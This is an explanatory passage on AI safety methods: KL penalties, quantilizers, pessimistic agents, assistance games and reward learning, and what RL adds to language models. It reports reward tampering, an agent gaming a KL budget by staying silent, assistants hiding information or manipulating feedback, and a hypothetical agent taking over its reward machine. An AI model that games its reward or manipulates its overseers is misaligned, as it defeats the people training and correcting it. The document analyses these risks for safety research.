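AI companies rarely use quantilizers, but they have often used a related method when training language models. They begin with a model that imitates human text, and then train it by RL with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and the base policy p:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/p(a)].

A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything it might do by 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q). This is 4.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for q = 0.01 and 13.8 nats for q = 0.000001.

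A limit on KL divergence protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer with the same divergence, because it only limits an average. Suppose a catastrophic action has a probability of one in a trillion under the base policy. An agent that took it 10% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a divergence of only 2.4 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer, with a divergence of 4.6 nats, would take it with a probability of at most one in 10 billion.

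In the usual version, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that does this best:

π(a) ∝ p(a) e^(r(a)/λ).

The agent multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose an ordinary reply has a reward of 0.5, and a strange one has a reward of 1 and a base probability of one in 10,000. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the agent gives the strange reply about 1.5% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it does so about 69% of the time. Halving the penalty weight can therefore turn a reward flaw that has little effect into one that dominates the agent's behavior.

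How well the penalty works also depends on how rare large errors in the reward are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when these errors are rare enough (light-tailed), the best policies become arbitrarily useful as developers relax the penalty. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They measured reward models that appeared to have light tails, but warn that future sources of reward may not.

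### Why a human-like base policy may not be enough

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that Cohen's problem with uncertain base policies also undermines KL penalties. Its theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible model of the human demonstrator. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps:

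1. Take any program that predicts people well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly maximal reward.
2. Until E happens, both programs fit the data equally well. If the second is Δ bits longer, it keeps 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, no matter how much data the imitator has seen.
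3. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-maximizing behavior a share of at least about 2^(−Δ).
4. An RL agent can switch to that behavior at a total cost of at most about Δ bits of KL divergence, however long it continues afterwards.

The extra length Δ is a sum of four parts:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. U is the function to maximize, E is the event, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a plan. The search also needs the number vξ, which is the value it aims for multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far. The instruction to add up rewards is very short, and so are the descriptions of many new events, such as the calendar reaching a certain year.

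More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event that has never occurred becomes more complex. But its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

If Δ were 1,000 bits (about 690 nats), an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token could switch after about 70,000 tokens, provided that it could save up its unused allowance. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. Other measures of distance may be worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly copies a trusted person.

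No real model considers every program, so the researchers tested whether a language model shows anything similar. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B was the agent's base policy and also played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then built an agent that was strictly limited to a total of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

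With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rounds of silence. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost no more nats. The agent with 10 nats did the same with moderate success.

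When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something the base model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. The base model therefore seems to have assigned this behaviour a much higher probability than it has among real teachers.

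The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behavior that people would not show. But silence was simple for reasons unrelated to reward, whereas the theorem requires reward-maximizing behavior to be simple because it maximizes reward. The result also comes from only a few training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

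They propose using the cautious imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the imitator's shortlist includes the true model of the demonstrator, any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator, and it cannot take an action the demonstrator would never take. In an unfamiliar situation there may be no action within the budget, in which case the agent has to stop or ask. The researchers say they have a plan for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not for the best possible performance, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the imitator.

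### Recent training without the penalty

In October 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* described all cutting-edge language models as RL agents with a KL penalty. Some published training methods have since dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong for training models to reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such a model moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check of the final answer, which is harder to exploit. However, the result of that check still reaches the agent through a physical process, so the original incentive to tamper remains.

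*DAPO* dropped the penalty and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 50%. The published breakdown assigns the whole increase to five other changes, so it doesn't show what dropping the penalty gained. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that the penalty may be unnecessary and may hold training back. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation needed to run a second copy of the model for comparison.

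*APO* (2025) more directly compared training with and without the penalty, using a model that handles both text and images. Without the penalty, the model learned reasoning tasks faster and did better on them, but it lost some of its earlier knowledge and did worse on general tests. *GuirlVG* (2025) trained a model to find items on a computer screen and found that too weak a penalty lowered performance on the task itself. Its best results came from a penalty that grew with the reward.

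Other developers have kept the penalty. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalyst research, uses one partly to prevent "exploitative outputs". *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a common RL method collapsed without a KL penalty when rewards were rare. But that penalty kept the model close to its own recent behavior, which stabilizes training but doesn't keep the model close to human behavior.

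None of these experiments measured tampering. They show that dropping the penalty can speed up learning on a particular task and that keeping it can protect a model's other abilities, so the capability cost depends on what the developer wants from the model. In these experiments, developers set the penalty mainly by its effect on performance. A penalty chosen this way is unlikely to be strict enough to prevent tampering, even if the base policy copied a person perfectly.

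### Agents that assume the worst

A pessimistic agent also stays near familiar behavior, but it does so because it treats anything new as possibly disastrous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has a list of possible models of the world and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. The agent starts with the most probable model and adds others until their combined weight reaches a fraction β, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the lowest reward that any model in this set predicts for it, and picks the plan for which that reward is highest.

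Suppose the agent can follow a familiar procedure or a new one, and three models remain in its set.

| Plan (invented figures) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedure | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New procedure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that gave the three models equal weight would choose the new procedure, which averages 0.6, compared with about 0.57 for the familiar one. The pessimistic agent chooses the familiar procedure because its worst case is 0.5 and the new one's is 0.

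Pessimism alone would stop the agent from learning that the new procedure works, so a human mentor explores on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were right. If that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

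Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

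The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened. Besides the true model of the world, the agent's list contains a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No data can separate the two before E happens. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the agent's set, so every plan that would immediately cause E has a worst case of 0, and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

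1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the true model's starting weight and c is the twin's starting weight divided by w. The theorem on KL penalties relies on a similar twin. There, the imitator can't rule out that people would start to maximize reward after a new event, and the RL agent takes advantage of this. Here, the agent can't rule out that a new event would end all reward, and so it avoids the event.

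Seizing control of the reward for the first time is such an event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it unless the mentor does first. But β may have to be extremely high. For example, if w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that cover 99.99999% of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start can help by increasing the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

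The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. The first cure for a disease is also unprecedented, and some model in the set may predict that it ends all reward. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every simple new catastrophe will also leave equally simple breakthroughs to its mentor. This may matter little in routine work, where the agent can still combine familiar actions better than people do, but it could remove most of the agent's value in research. Cohen was more optimistic on the Hear This Idea podcast, saying that an agent could generalize a great deal from watching ordinary human actions and would probably outperform people.

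Nobody knows how long the agent would take to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved only what happens in the limit, and they note that the usual finite guarantees are impossible in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The ideal agent also requires far too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which an extreme form of worst-case planning did more harm than good, so β would need careful tuning in practice.

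Cohen pointed to a practical version called RAMBO, by Marc Rigter and co-authors, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that learns to earn reward, and the other is a model of the world that learns to predict as little reward as possible while still fitting past data. The researchers tested it on learning from a fixed set of records, where pessimism helps because the agent can't try actions the records don't cover. Cohen thought a scaled-up version might plausibly lead to a safe agent with superhuman abilities.

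## Agents that treat reward as evidence about an unknown goal

An agent can search for the best long-term plan without trying to get a high reward if its designers give it a different aim. A reward learner, for example, treats rewards, instructions and human behavior as evidence about people's unknown goal, and pursues whatever goal the evidence supports.

Suppose an agent tidies an office and a manager rates the result from 0 to 10. A reward maximizer gains by typing in a 10 itself. A reward learner treats a 10 from the manager as evidence that the manager likes the office this way. Forging ratings would only deprive it of evidence, because a 10 it typed itself is not a sign of what the manager likes.

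### From watching people to helping them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses records of someone's behavior to find a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary RL is given a reward function and finds good behavior. IRL requires a model of how people choose. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person in situation s takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the highest total reward the person could expect after taking that action. A higher β means the person picks the best action more reliably, and at β = 0 the person chooses at random.

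*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone make coffee might learn the goal of getting coffee for itself instead of for the person. IRL also assumes that people do the task as efficiently as they can, but a good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show the robot where to find more coffee.

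They proposed a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It works as follows:

1. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every goal θ that the person might have.
2. The person, who knows θ, takes an action.
3. The robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule: P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) P(θ).
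4. The robot takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting what it could still learn from the person later.

In their example, the person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and a mixture to be worth 50, so it makes staples. Watching the person raises the average value of the robot's work from 50 to about 66.7, while knowing θ exactly would raise it only to 67.8.

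The person also has a reason to teach the robot. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

### When a question is worth its cost

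A reward learner asks a question when the answer could change its decision and is worth more than the wait. In an invented example, a company tells an agent to clear an old server. The agent is 80% sure that the company wants the files deleted, but the company might still need them. The agent can delete the files, archive them at some expense, or first ask an employee, whose answer is right 95% of the time. Asking lowers the agent's payoff by 1.

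| Action (invented figures) | Value if the company wants the files deleted (80%) | Value if it needs them (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Archive now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then act | 8.7 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

If the employee says "delete", Bayes' rule raises the agent's estimate from 80% to 0.76/0.77, or 98.7%, and it deletes the files. If the employee says "keep", the estimate falls to 17.4% and it archives them. Asking is the best choice as long as the loss from asking is less than about 4.1. If waiting for the answer would cause a larger loss, the agent archives the files, and the company misses most of the benefit of deleting them.

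The agent gains nothing by writing the employee's answer itself, because its estimate would stay at 80% and its best action would still be to archive the files. With these figures, it deletes the files without asking once its estimate passes about 97%.

### Does the incentive to tamper disappear?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares a reward maximizer with a reward learner in a small grid world. The user wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the program that calculates its reward initially rewards collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, but the agent can also change the program by stepping on certain squares. The reward maximizer's best strategy is to make the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect them all. A reward learner that knows it can trust the user visits the user first,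 then collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues showed that a reward learner's only reason to influence its evidence is to make it more informative, given three assumptions:

- The evidence affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It carries no information about how the world works, apart from people's goals.
- People's goals don't concern the evidence itself.

The goal must also be a fixed fact that the agent can't change. If an agent will adopt whatever goal its user states on Friday, it has a reason to persuade the user before then to choose an easy one. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can't change the conclusion it expects to reach. The agent with the old server meets this condition. It expects a 77% chance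 of ending at 98.7% and a 23% chance of ending at 17.4%, which averages to the 80% it started with.

An agent that wants more informative evidence can still behave badly. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. A milder case is an assistant that books 50 trips for someone and doesn't know whether they prefer trains or planes. If the train is much cheaper today, the traveler will take it either way, so the assistant might hide the prices once to learn which they prefer and use that for the other 49 trips. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that the best assistant sometimes has to hide information like this if the person considers only the immediate result of each choice. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly. An assistant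 may also hide information from someone who makes more mistakes when they know more.

Cohen challenges the third assumption on Hear This Idea. Human actions reach the agent through a camera or keyboard, just as rewards do. People might be acting to make their lives better. But their actions also reliably cause a machine to record human-like inputs, and an agent might conclude that this is their purpose. It would then take over the machine to keep such inputs coming. This is the same as the camera hypothesis, except that human actions replace the number on the box.

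Cohen allowed that a reward learner might find this explanation much less plausible from the start, and there is some reason to expect that. Wanting coffee explains why someone boils water instead of opening a window. Wanting a machine to record human-like inputs explains this only if the hypothesis also describes what people usually do in kitchens, which makes the hypothesis more complex. But a good reward learner already has a detailed model of people, so using that model may add little complexity.

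If both explanations predict the same actions, more data will not change their relative weights. A recording hypothesis that starts with a millionth of the weight keeps about a millionth, and the agent won't act on it because taking over the machine would be a disaster under the far more probable explanation. If the hypothesis starts with half the weight, it keeps half, and the agent may act on it. The design therefore removes the incentive to tamper only if the designers get the prior right, and they can't simply inspect a trained neural network to find its prior.

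An agent can also receive corrupted evidence without seeking it. The forum post *CIRL Wireheading* gives an example with two states of the world. In one of them, a fault makes the supervisor's attempts to leave look like attempts to stay. The agent concludes that the supervisor likes this state and remains there. Nothing the supervisor does in the other state corrects the mistake, because no action there leads to the faulty state. Requiring several sources of evidence would help, but a whole group of states could be faulty in the same way.

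The agent could allow for such faults if it knew how they affect its evidence. But Everitt and colleagues note that it can't learn this from its data, because it never observes the true goal. The designers therefore have to specify how evidence depends on goals, and Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe evidence that the agent has corrupted. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* argues that when several AI systems learn from the same people, one system may gain by manipulating those people to change what the others learn.

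### The cost of working out the goal

A reward learner keeps its long planning horizon, so it can pursue results that take years. It can also choose actions like AlphaGo's move 37, which no overseer would have approved in advance. Neither a demonstrator nor an overseer limits its performance. It loses capability because it has to work out what people want, and because it pursues the wrong goal when it misjudges this.

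A wrong model of people can make the agent too confident. If the employee's answers about the server are right only 60% of the time, a "delete" should raise the agent's estimate to 86%, which still makes archiving the better choice. But an agent that assumes the answers are right 95% of the time becomes confident enough to delete the files.

The agent may also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she chooses them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

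They proved that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. To illustrate their example with numbers, suppose that finishing a product gives a reward of 100 and requires one step of preparation, which gives a reward of -1. After each product, the agent must wait an average of 100 steps before it can prepare another. Making products gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. But suppose the agent has learned to value each step of preparation at 5, because people seemed pleased to see it. The agent then estimates that it will get 5 per step if it prepares forever and about 1 per step if it finishes products. It therefore prepares forever, and its true reward is -1 per step.

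Marklund and colleagues also showed that a common way of learning rewards from human comparisons produces this confusion when people judge a step by what they expect to follow it. MONA needs such ratings because its agent looks only one step ahead, but a long-horizon agent that treats them as rewards counts the future twice. The theorem about severe harm covers only this simple example, though Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely when the end is hard to reach often and the means is easy to repeat.

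Even unlimited data about someone's behavior may not reveal their goal. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts 1/(1 + t) times as much as an immediate one. Psychologists often find that this fits people better than the γ^t used in RL. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. After joining, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

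An assistant watching this person has to decide whether to encourage them to exercise. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment of the type they studied, any reward function has a counterpart that would produce the same behavior in such a person but call for different behavior from an agent that discounts in the usual way. The assistant therefore can't tell which of the two is right by watching the person. Asking them might reveal this, but the assistant would then need a model of how people's answers relate to what they want.

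People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied what an observer can infer from someone like this, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They proved results for two kinds of learner:

- If all the observer knows is that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best. Assuming that the latest choice is the favorite works almost as well as the person's own choices. But no method can reliably learn how much the person likes the alternatives, because someone who always watches thrillers might find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.
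- If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates become accurate over time, the observer can learn the strength of their preferences by counting choices. With β = 1, the person picks a film worth 2 more than another about e² ≈ 7.4 times as often.

Occasional mistakes are therefore useful evidence, but only if the observer knows β. An observer that assumes β = 1 when it is really 2 will think the person's preferences are twice as strong as they are. The strength of a preference matters most when an assistant has to make trade-offs, as it would in most office jobs. These results are all theoretical.

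### A test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Considering many possible goals takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced an assistance game to a planning problem with a single decision-maker, but each choice includes a rule for what the person would do under each possible goal. With 5 human actions and 10 goals, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly 10 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponentially faster method that uses the fact that the person knows everything relevant, including the goal. Even so, experiments before 2025 usually had about ten possible goals or fewer.

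*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger problem. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each of the grid's 1,100 positions can hold any of ten block types, counting air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The person and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

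Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard RL method, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. In one variation, they rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the history of the session and estimates the probability of each block type at each position. It also predicts the person's next action. A search like AlphaGo Zero's then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. Describing the likely house takes only 11,000 probabilities, but the description is approximate. It can show that each roof block is equally likely to be wood or stone, but not that the whole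 roof must be made of the same material.

Training the assistants required a simulated person. The researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people and trained a network to imitate them, but small errors accumulated and the network built too slowly. After 10 minutes, it had completed 41% of the house, compared with 80% for real people. Adding a search for good moves raised the network's figure to 75%. The researchers used the network both with and without search to test assistants on houses that had not appeared in training.

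| Assistant | Simulated person | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitation only | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | Imitation only | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best variation of PPO | Imitation only | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation only | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | Imitation with search | 90.0% | 245 | – |
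| Imitator of people building | Imitation with search | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, trained further on a human assistant | Imitation with search | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation with search | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the model that imitated a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones.

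Estimating an unknown goal separately can thus improve performance over ordinary RL, although AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO also comes from planning with a model. The comparison with imitation is weaker, because only about nine of the recorded sessions included a human assistant to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant on human ratings, which would have been the closest comparison to a commercial chatbot. They also gave no assistant a way to tamper with its reward, so the experiment measures usefulness and not safety.

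AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training and let the network choose actions directly. Running it this way takes less compute but weakens the safety argument, which is about agents that choose actions using their estimate of the goal. A network that has learned to act like such an agent may stop doing so in an unfamiliar situation.

The training also relied on the simulator having the plan of each house, which let it calculate the true reward and correct the network's guesses about the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models by having one model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. They expect less deception than in training on human ratings, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge. Developers would still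 have to protect the judge from tampering, because an assistant that fooled it would get a high reward.

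## What long-horizon reinforcement learning adds, and what it spoils

The capability cost of a restricted design depends on how well an unrestricted agent would do the same work. The closest products on sale today are language models trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. This training has made them much better at work that a program can check, but it can also teach them to cheat.

### How companies train an agent

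A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This imitation learning produces a base model. Many developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a smaller set of chosen examples, such as records of someone using a search tool well. In the last stage, RL, the model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts.

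In a common RL method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all 8 attempts fail, these numbers are all 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

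The first token of an attempt gets as much credit as the last, so the optimization horizon is the whole attempt. An early action gets credit for everything that happens later, which MONA prevents.

Training attempts in published experiments are often short. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search at most five times before answering. Companies can train on much longer tasks, since their best models now finish work that takes a person about a week. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A training attempt at a task that takes a person a week would therefore probably last no more than a day or two.

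That is far from planning over months or years. A model can write a five-year business plan, but rewarding it for the plan's real results would mean waiting five years, so in practice someone or something has to judge the plan now. Current agents therefore already have a limited training horizon, and a rule against training on year-long outcomes would take away little that companies now use. But the rule wouldn't necessarily prevent tampering, because a day-long attempt at a task can contain thousands of actions, and the earlier example of tampering needed only 1,000 steps of preparation.

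### Does RL add abilities or make them more reliable?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute about what RL contributes. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL by their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of attempts, while an RL model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the base model scores 2% and the RL model 50%. With 128 attempts, the base model scores about 92% and the RL model still scores 50%.

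Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Another RL model led by nearly 30% with one attempt but fell behind with more.

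The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's results. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

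If that is right, a company could get much of RL's benefit by drawing 128 answers from the base model and keeping one that passes a check. As with the quantilizer, no answer would become more than 128 times as likely as it was under the base model. But the company would have to generate 128 answers each time it needed one, whereas with RL the search happens once, during training. The company would also need a reliable check whenever the model was in use.

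Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. An imitator can therefore exceed its base model without being trained on a reward itself. But if the stronger model learned by RL, the argument that imitators are safe because the people they imitate are safe doesn't apply.

Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with agents that use a search tool. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 problems. One copy imitated expert records that the researchers built from annotated answers, while the other learned by GRPO from whether its final answer was correct. This table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

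| Type of problem | Base model | Fine-tuned copy | RL copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without a search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two searches that don't depend on each other | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The third type includes questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. On these questions, RL widened the range of solvable problems and fine-tuning narrowed it. The RL copy solved 9 problems that the fine-tuned copy never did, and the fine-tuned copy solved 1 that the RL copy never did. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. RL's advantage over the base model is less certain. The RL copy gained 5 problems and lost 1, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

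Of all 300 problems, the base model solved 243, the fine-tuned copy 247 and the RL copy 251. The differences are small. The fine-tuned copy was trained on artificial records, and it might have learned more from records of real people searching.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer advantage for RL on four multi-turn tasks, where the RL models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that RL with a suitable curriculum can also extend reasoning beyond the base model, although Yue and colleagues had found no such gain in that setting. But a survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), says that models trained with RL mostly remain within the limits of their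 base models.

On long tasks, the two sides may be describing the same change. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A base model that gets each step right 60% of the time has a 0.2% chance of finishing the task at least once in 64 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 80% per step, that chance rises to 52%. A test with 64 attempts would record this as a new ability, although the base model could already do every step.

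### Recovering from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the improvement in individual steps and mostly did not find it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, then put the base and RL versions in identical situations partway through a task and had each propose 16 actions. In FrozenLake, a simple grid game, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a programming task, they scored the code from each step by the share of tests it passed.

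| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the RL version's next step was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a deliberately inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, base version | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, RL version | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The RL version was no better at ordinary steps, but much better after something went wrong. Its advantage appeared late in an attempt and shrank when the agent had few turns left. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Some of this fall may not be a real loss, since a programmer who writes a few lines to locate a fault would also fail the tests at that step. But Zhu and colleagues warn that lower step quality could matter in financial or database work, where an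 agent can't undo a bad action.

Practice in the environment can also teach an imitation learner to recover from mistakes, without any reward for results. Zhu and colleagues compared RL with the base model, not with an imitator that had practiced and asked an expert what to do, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain requires long-horizon reward and how much could come from practice alone.

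They also tried giving feedback on each step. In FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move kept performance steady even with few turns, which fits the proof that MONA loses nothing when approval is perfect. On a test of calling software tools, where nobody can calculate the exact value of a step, two methods meant to give finer-grained feedback did about as well as plain GRPO. Varying the number of turns during training was simpler and worked better. It improved performance across different turn limits and reduced the decline in single-step performance.

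Their results also suggest how far RL moves a model from its base policy. On computer-terminal tasks, the base model assigned the RL model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. Over whole successful attempts, however, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228. The experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* limited the average of this number, the KL divergence, to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Much of the 228 may come from harmless changes in wording, but a limit that strict on a whole attempt would probably rule out an agent like this one.

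### What measurements of task length show

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needed.

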